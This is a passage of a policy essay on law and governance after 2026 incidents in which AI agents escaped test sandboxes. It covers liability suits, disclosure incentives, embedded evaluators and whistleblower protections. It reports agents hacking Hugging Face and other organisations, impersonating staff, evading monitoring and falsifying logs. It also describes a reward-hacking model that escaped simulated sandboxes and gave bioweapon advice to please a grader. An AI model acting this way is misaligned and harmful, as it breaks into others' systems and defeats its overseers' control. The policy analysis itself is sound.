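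The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful for containment failures. In some claims based on fault, it would have let courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused what its AI system did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims must now rely on national laws, which differ a good deal. For example, French law generally allows claims for purely financial loss, while German negligence law mostly does not.

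### Blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This largely closes Matthias's responsibility gap in Californian civil cases. But the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another party.

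The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack depends heavily on AB 316. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

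LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's own computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else's computer to be accessed. "Knowingly" is easier to prove than the CFAA's "intentionally", and "causing" fits a company that set the agents running. But OpenAI can deny that it knew its agents were entering Hugging Face in July. AB 316 probably does not prevent this defense, because it differs from arguing that the agents acted autonomously. The best response is that OpenAI already knew its agents were getting out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that the agents took control of the internal software service on 26 June, nine days before OpenAI took it offline. A court might still want proof that OpenAI knew the agents were entering other people's computers.

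LASST also has to explain why it can sue, since the agents did not attack it. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge an unlawful business practice if they lost money or property as a result. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation's diverted staff time can count as such a loss, but OpenAI will probably argue that briefing people about AI safety is LASST's normal work. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was taking no action.

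LASST is seeking an injunction but no damages. The proposed order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. If the court granted it and another agent escaped by accident, the parties could again dispute whether OpenAI had acted knowingly.

### California's suit and the case against five companies

A state attorney general can sue without showing a personal loss. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its safety. He also claims that OpenAI misled users and the public by describing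 its tests as secure and closely monitored.

Public nuisance is a flexible doctrine, and Californian courts have used it to make former manufacturers of lead paint pay towards removing the paint from homes. Bonta has to show that the danger affects a considerable number of people. His case is helped by the fact that agents entered dozens of organisations and, according to the state, reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI could reply that most of the public has lost nothing, and that a court should not use an old and vague doctrine to supervise AI research.

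The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI promised and whether it was true. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. He is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Ten misleading statements would lead to penalties of at most $25,000 if the court counted each statement, but the maximum would be $2.5 billion if it counted each misled user and there were a million of them.

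Some of Bonta's factual allegations will need testing. He says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but in OpenAI's August chronology, its own monitoring alert came first. A trial could resolve such differences with internal records and sworn testimony.

Four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to make them halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their complaint cites executives' own warnings about AI, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These warnings show that the companies took the dangers seriously, but they are weaker evidence than an alert about a particular sandbox, because an engineer could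 not tell from them which test to stop.

Private groups' suits can also fail before a court considers such evidence. In 2025 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a resident's suit to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. The claims included public nuisance and negligent design, but the resident lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The court allowed the resident to amend most of the claims. State courts in California can be more generous about standing, which may be one reason the groups sued there.

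### The Federal Trade Commission

To act against a misleading safety claim, the FTC must show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A false claim that a chatbot protects its users' data clearly meets this test, but a false claim about how the company isolates its research models might not, because many customers would buy the chatbot anyway.

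The agency can also challenge a practice as unfair without identifying a false claim. It must then show that the practice causes consumers substantial injury, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. In a case about the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court accepted in 2015 that weak cybersecurity can be unfair in this sense. But hackers had stolen the payment details of Wyndham's own customers, whereas the agents attacked outsiders and mostly took no personal data.

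The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act of this kind. It can obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years and may require regular outside assessments. A company that breaks the order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. For containment, the assessments could be more useful than a fine because an independent assessor would keep checking the company.

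The FTC confirmed in late September that it was investigating AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Axios later reported that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. These demands work much like subpoenas, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. Neither an investigation nor a demand means the agency has found a violation.

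### How much existing law covers

The privacy group EPIC writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "no law has an AI exemption." On this view, existing liability law applies to AI agents even though they are new. OpenAI ran software that it knew could hack, saw it get onto the internet, and continued. A chemical company that saw a tank leaking and kept using it would expect to pay, even if no law mentioned that particular tank. The state can sue if the direct victim does not.

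The companies' best argument is that ordinary law applies to them but they have not broken it. Nobody intended the attacks, which rules out most hacking charges. Negligence law mainly protects against injury and physical damage, which hardly anyone suffered, and a model in a laboratory is not a product on the market. California also rejected SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and then passed SB 53 without one, so the companies can argue that judges should not create a similar duty through nuisance law.

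That last argument is much weaker than the points about intent and damage, because passing one AI law does not cancel the rest of negligence law. Criminal liability looks unlikely on the public evidence. Civil liability for the Hugging Face attack is quite plausible, mainly because of the earlier alerts, but Hugging Face might recover little of what it spent. The civil case would be weaker for a first escape that nobody had reason to expect. Johnson (2026) is similarly cautious in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, concluding that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer.

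The second premise of the argument for precise rules, that general law does not fill the gap, is therefore too strong. General law already lets several forums demand an account from OpenAI, even if nobody yet knows what the company will have to pay. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September without relying on any incident-reporting law, and OpenAI then admitted to more than 80 losses of control. But he says OpenAI still refuses to describe all the incidents it knows about, and he began asking only after Hugging Face had detected an intruder in its servers.

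## Whether voluntary practice is enough

Much of what the public knows about the containment failures of 2026 comes from accounts that no law clearly required companies to publish. The third premise of the argument for precise rules is that such voluntary practice cannot replace law, because the company chooses what to disclose, when and to whom, and also chooses who may investigate.

### What companies chose in 2026

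Google's case shows how much freedom a company has over when to disclose an incident. Fischer and Presta report that its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. In Australia, OpenAI chose to report a break-in by emailing an inbox for routine security tips, where nobody recognised what the message was reporting. When OpenAI let people from METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face attack, the agreed questions mostly left out the company's conduct.

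A company's choice of what to disclose is harder to criticise, because a selective account can be accurate. In an example about research speed rather than containment, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with a private version of the same report. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it left readers with a different impression, and they learned this only because Anthropic had let METR read the private version.

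### Reasons to disclose without a law

The reply to this argument is that companies told the public much more than any law required. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack included the alerts its staff had mishandled. Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research centre on AI governance, notes that EU rules do not require independent investigations of incidents or make developers routinely share the lessons with each other. Such investigations happened voluntarily in 2026 and produced concrete lessons, although GovAI adds that their narrow scope left important questions open. A report under California's SB 53 could have been confidential and only a few sentences long, so the public probably learned more from OpenAI's voluntary account than it would have from one that met the legal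 minimum.

Defenders of voluntary practice also argue that outsiders can punish a company for staying silent about an incident. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October, when the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they got back to the real one twice. Both organisations published detailed accounts on the same day in November, though no regulator had asked them to. Trajectory's account included a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely thinks both organisations stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish.

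That explanation is plausible, but it depends on the victim knowing what happened. Hugging Face could publish because it had caught the intruder, whereas Services Australia could not have published anything before OpenAI's email arrived. Rivals might want a competitor's incidents exposed, but they seldom see inside its test environments, and several had incidents of their own to explain.

Neely also looks to insurers. In the nineteenth century they funded Lloyd's Register to assess which ships were likely to sink, and in 1894 fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices. An insurer can ask an AI company about past incidents before selling it cover, and may refuse to pay a claim if the answers were false. But shipwrecks were hard to hide and common enough for insurers to learn from. Insurers have much less experience of AI agents escaping containment, and Anthropic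 has warned that a catastrophic incident might be uninsurable.

Investors have more money at stake, and a company that misleads them may face a lawsuit. But an investor who wants to sell shares next year may prefer that a minor break-in stays private. Pressure from outsiders is therefore strongest when they are already likely to find out about an incident.

### When silence pays

A company that cares only about its costs will disclose an incident if it expects silence to cost more. Suppose that disclosure costs D in legal fees, lost customers and bad publicity. Silence costs nothing if nobody finds out. If somebody does, which happens with probability q, the company pays D plus an extra C for having hidden the incident. The expected cost of silence is q × (D + C), so the company will disclose if q is greater than D / (D + C).

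With invented figures of $10 million for D and $40 million for C, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. A fine for silence raises the cost of being caught and so lowers the threshold:

| Fine for silence | Total cost if somebody finds out | Disclosure pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 20% |
| $1 million | $51 million | 19.6% |
| $50 million | $100 million | 10% |
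| $150 million | $200 million | 5% |

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million barely changes the company's decision about whether to disclose. If the company thinks it has a 5% chance of exposure, silence has an expected cost of $2.5 million without a fine, compared with $10 million for disclosure. A fine would have to exceed $150 million to make disclosure cheaper. An audit that raised the chance of exposure to 25% would make disclosure cheaper without a fine, because the expected cost of silence would rise to $12.5 million. The EU's much larger maximum fines could also change the decision, but only for events that clearly fall under the duty to report.

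A reporting law can also reduce D, because a company that discloses alone looks more dangerous than its competitors, and it would not stand out if they all had to file the same report. If that cut D to $4 million, the threshold would fall to 4/44, or about 9%, a slightly larger drop than a $50 million fine would produce.

The model treats the company as one calculating person, although an executive with a product launch next month may care little about exposure in two years' time. It also ignores pride, conscience and the habit of obeying the law. Some companies disclose because they want credit for openness or think other developers should hear about a danger. The probability of exposure and the damage it does are also connected, since a serious incident is more likely to come out and does more harm to the company when it does.

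A company can also delay disclosure, which the model does not include as an option. It can prepare a statement and publish it only if a reporter calls. If nobody calls, the company avoids the harm of disclosing, and if someone does, exposure is probably less damaging than if it had been caught unprepared. A disclosure deadline would help because waiting past it would itself be a violation.

Most importantly, the company's calculation omits the harm to outsiders. An early warning might have let Services Australia fix its website and check its records months sooner, but the company counts that benefit only if the agency, a court or the public penalizes it for the delay. Even a company that estimates q perfectly can therefore stay silent when disclosure would be better overall.

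### Whether companies keep their promises

The best evidence on how companies treat voluntary commitments predates the 2026 incidents. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight commitments, including on outside testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

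These scores measure only what outsiders can confirm. A company might guard its weights very well and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. But a public promise does little to hold a company accountable if the public can't tell whether the company has kept it. The scores also call for caution because OpenAI, which scored best on public commitments in 2025, took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a known break-in in 2026.

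Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has a similar limit, because it awards points for specific disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* explains, for example, that a company earns one point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and saying how website owners can opt out. It can earn that point whether or not the opt-out is generous. The average score in the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also revised the questions and added companies. This is some evidence that voluntary transparency can shrink, and no regulator could have objected to the fall.

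In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged to do the same. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

### METR at Anthropic

Companies used to let outsiders test a model mainly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how a company monitors its agents or responds to an alert. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can, in principle, examine both.

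Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. It says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see the sensitive material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have narrower rights to publish. The company is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

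Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six METR employees can publish without Anthropic having a veto. But Anthropic can require redactions. The first big report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but readers cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary.

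METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of important evidence showing what it could and could not discuss. This is better than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, under which readers might not know that something was missing. It also improves on METR's earlier arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models and other private information, and each approved which non-public information about itself would appear.

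METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem, it thought, was that a survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access five months later.

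Some critics think the arrangement is still far too weak. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

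The point about ties is fair, but the field is small, and a strict ban might exclude many of the people who understand these models. The lack of authority is a more serious weakness. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. A bank supervisor works for a regulator, has a legal right to see the bank's records, and can stay even if the bank objects. METR has none of these powers. In Bovens's terms, it can question and judge Anthropic, but only those who read its report can impose consequences.

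### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

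In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that the terms of its access are "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, and will report which requests OpenAI declined and whether the refusals affected its conclusions.

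Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. That would be a severe limit after another attack like the one on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of that attack. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so at least some people outside management will know them, but the public will not.

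According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm.

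This rule could prevent the publication of gossip and honest mistakes. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alert, and the only record is a private message. Apollo might be able to say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something important, but not what it was. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

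Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, looks more like a contractor because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in its favour, but a company that might still sell to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

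As OpenAI describes them, none of the four assignments involves testing whether agents can escape its sandboxes or whether it tells victims about break-ins. METR comes closest, because it will search the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing monitors missed, and could find an escape there. But it might never learn of an agent that broke into a website during a different run, as in the Medicare case. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

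### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who know where to look and feel free to say so. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The report said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

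The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the company cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him but gave no further details, and that talking to METR was his job. According to a letter from the three, Balesni's work involved other companies, and he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the letter also said the company's communications about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety.

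On 9 October OpenAI described the matter as a breach of trust and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. A company may have good reasons for withholding this, including the privacy of the people it dismissed. It also has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and employees who believe they are helping safety can still break a reasonable rule. But without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fired the researchers for a serious leak or for unwelcome candour.

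EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute about how staff may work with outside evaluators. The firings' effect on other employees depends little on who is right. An engineer who has read about them will probably hesitate to mention an awkward incident to an assessor, especially one not on the engineer's list of approved contacts. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing exactly what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those terms.

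### What the law offers insiders

SB 53 protects employees only when they report to certain recipients. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, explains that a protected report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. These recipients do not include METR. The Act also does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, and it does not explicitly protect disclosures to the public, even when danger is imminent.

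Any employee can report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Employees whose jobs include managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk without alleging a violation. LawAI thinks this second group probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, but the wording is unclear enough that a court may have to decide.

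If OpenAI had fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang for raising such a danger with a manager, the Act could help them, but it probably would not protect the conversations with METR. An employee who told the Attorney General about the Medicare break-in would have had a reasonable claim to protection under California's general whistleblower law, because unauthorised access to a government computer looks like a crime. The employee would need only reasonable cause to believe it was one, even if that belief turned out to be wrong.

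Contractors have less protection, although AI companies often use them for safety tests. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, said just after it passed that he could not recall the details behind the amendments.

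The state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat to the company. If a dismissed employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. LawAI says an employee who wins could also recover damages, but Tech Policy Press criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts further litigation over what employees can claim.

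SB 53's anonymous internal channel lets an employee avoid some of that risk, and large developers must send the employee monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. But few people may know about a particular escape, so a manager could often guess who reported it, and LawAI notes that the Act does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out. AIWI, a group that advises AI company staff, cites research on federal whistleblower cases in which more than nine in ten corporate employees alleging retaliation had raised their concerns internally. Reporting internally therefore does not guarantee safety, though the figure does not prove that it is more dangerous than reporting externally, because most people raise a concern with their employer first.

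In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that the law places a heavier moral responsibility on employees than the legal one it places on companies, and that much will depend on how the state interprets it. Many of the incidents of 2026 fell below the threshold at which a company must report, so an employee who wants to tell the government about a similar incident has to identify some other legal violation or report it without clear protection. OpenAI employees spoke to Reuters about the German wiki, but the Act does not list the press among the recipients to whom disclosures are protected.

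## Whether precise rules would slow safety research

The last premise of the argument for precise rules is that they would solve the problem without doing too much harm. Someone could accept the other premises and still reject this one, because most of the known incidents of 2026 happened during tests, which companies run partly to make AI safer. If the law makes such tests slow, expensive or legally risky, companies may run fewer of them, and everyone will then know less about what the models can do.

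### The case against precise rules

The objection combines several claims:

- Many incidents arise in tests meant to find dangers, so penalties fall hardest on the companies that test most.
- Fixed technical rules soon go out of date.
- Engineers who expect a court to read their messages write less candidly.
- Paperwork takes up the time of safety staff, who are scarce.
- Large companies can bear the costs more easily than small ones.

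Different people make different parts of the argument that precise rules would slow safety research, and some of them favour regulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports the claim about testing. It describes hacking evaluations as "unusually likely to produce the behaviors seen in these incidents", because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times. On outdated rules, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that "responding prematurely risks entrenching ineffective policies". Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because of a similar worry about innovation, and David Sacks makes a version of the claim about large companies when he alleges regulatory capture.

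Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that stronger security for its tests and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI said this while asking California for a stricter law, so it evidently thinks the added security justifies the burden, or at least that its competitors should bear it too.

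Biologists debated a similar question after the anthrax attacks of 2001, when the United States tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens. According to the review article *Pathogen Security*, Casadevall and Relman suggested that the new policies might hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. A law meant to keep AI agents contained could have the same effect if it prevented researchers from studying how agents escape.

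The objection that precise rules would slow safety research is much stronger for containment rules than for reporting rules. A containment rule can forbid an experiment, whereas a report comes after the incident and mostly takes staff time.

### What a report costs

Anthropic's first review of its past tests gives a rough idea of the staff time. Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July, found incidents the next day, told the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, the sixth working day. If 20 people worked on it full-time, which is a guess, the review took 120 person-days, or $240,000 at $2,000 a day. If three people then needed three days to write a report for an authority, that would add nine person-days, or $18,000. Most of the expense is in the investigation, which Anthropic did without a law requiring it.

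A company with many incidents would have to write more reports. OpenAI has admitted to about 80 losses of control. Reporting all of them, at nine person-days each, would take about 720 person-days, or about three people's work for a year. A company of OpenAI's size could easily assign three people to this.

The more serious danger is that too many reports would make people careless. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. By spring 2026 automated monitors were flagging faulty environments faster than staff could deal with them, and in some cases human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. Staff who had to report every odd action by an agent might also start to dismiss real alerts. A reporting threshold that leaves out trivial events would reduce this risk.

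Searching old records can cost far more than reporting what a company already knows. When Anthropic widened its search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in detail, which would have cost $920,000 at an assumed ten cents each. A law requiring every developer to search its whole archive after each incident could therefore be expensive, although a large developer could still afford it.

Some of this work also improves safety. Anthropic explains that its July search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, and found a fourth incident in it, a break-in from January.

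Anthropic's experience also casts some doubt on whether security work must come at the expense of safety research. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Most of the reported disruption was to new product features. But product engineers can't easily replace specialists who can work out why a model falsified a log, and those specialists would probably have to help with the most serious reports.

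### Do reports punish the companies that test most?

Suppose one developer runs 10,000 hacking tests and an agent escapes in 0.1% of them, while another runs 500 tests and an agent escapes in 1%. The first reports ten incidents and the second reports five. Anyone who saw only those totals would think the first developer was twice as dangerous, although its agents escape one-tenth as often per test. The second could report even fewer incidents by running fewer tests.

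A reporting law can avoid most of this problem. SB 53 fines a company for failing to report an incident, but having one is not in itself a violation. Companies could also state on the reporting form how many tests they ran, so that officials could compare incident rates. And a company can't freely cut back on testing, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

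Confidentiality also makes reporting less risky for a company that tests a lot, but it leaves the public less able to judge that company. In October, Anthropic publicly described the kinds of unintended action it had found but withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency concerned and briefed the White House. A law could similarly require companies to give full details to an authority and a shorter account to everyone else.

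It would be better to exempt only what stays inside the test environment than to exempt tests altogether. Researchers could then let a model deceive a monitor repeatedly without filing anything. They would still have to report an agent that entered an outsider's server, because the intrusion affects the outsider in the same way whatever the test was for. SB 53 already has a narrow exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception. A general exemption would also cover the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's four break-ins and the UK institute's case, which would remove much of the reason for having the law.

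The objection is stronger against penalties for the escape itself. If the law fined developers $1 million for every escape, the more careful developer in the example would pay $10 million and the other would pay $5 million. Penalizing only the failure to take reasonable precautions would largely avoid this problem, but a regulator would then have to judge which precautions were reasonable.

### Candour and the fear of lawsuits

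There is good evidence that legal exposure changes what people write down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often restricted what investigators put in writing, and sometimes asked for no written report at all, because people suing the company might obtain it. This left the companies with less information to help them improve their defences.

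However, the lawyers mainly worried about lawsuits under general law, which AI companies face with or without a reporting rule. An engineer at OpenAI already has reason to be careful about writing in a message that the team lost control of a model again.

A vague reporting rule could discourage frank opinions about risk more than a precise one would. If the duty to report depends on whether an incident showed "materially increased" risk, an engineer's frank opinion may be the best evidence that the company had to report, and lawyers will want to discourage such opinions. If the duty depends on access to an outside system, a network log can settle most cases. A safe harbour that limited the use of reports in court could also help, although victims might then find it harder to prove their claims.

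### What computer-crime law did to security research

People who look for flaws in other organisations' software have worked under legal threat for decades. The US hacking law, the CFAA, does not define "without authorization", so a researcher may be unsure whether a test is a crime. In 2008 Boston's transit authority sued three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had found weaknesses in its fare cards. A judge temporarily barred them from presenting the work at a security conference. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended.

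It is harder to measure how much research the law prevented. In a 2016 survey by a working group convened by the US Commerce Department, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a software maker to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% said they generally did coordinate disclosure in some form. The survey can't show how many people abandoned a project or never started one because they feared legal action. Researchers who chose to answer may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

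The law has since become somewhat clearer. The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

This history doesn't count much against precise laws, though it is often a good argument against harsh ones. Researchers were afraid because the statute was vague and the penalties were severe, and clearer limits helped them most. For the same reason, Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators of AI.

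The proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators" would need similar care. Suppose a small nonprofit tests a model in a sandbox it has properly checked, and an agent escapes through an unknown flaw. If the nonprofit's staff could be prosecuted for that, many would sensibly refuse to run the test. A duty to report the escape within a few days would be much less frightening.

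### How a containment rule can forbid useful work

In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment that a carelessly written containment law would have banned. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn a high score without doing the task properly. They wanted to know whether cheating during training makes a model more willing to do harm.

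The researchers then put the model into simulated scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face attack and the UK institute's incident. Another language model invented the result of every action, so no real computer was at risk. The deliberately trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It also tried to get around safety monitoring and, to satisfy an automated grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

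The experiment is decent evidence that faulty training environments can contribute to escapes, though Anthropic says they are not the only cause. A law against training a model to attack computers might have made the research illegal, while a law against connecting such a model to outside systems would not have affected the experiment.

The wording of a rule matters just as much for sandbox tests. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. The model must have no internet access, people must supervise it closely, and ideally a second sandbox should surround the first. A rule against instructing a model to escape would prohibit one of the best ways to check that the sandbox can contain it.

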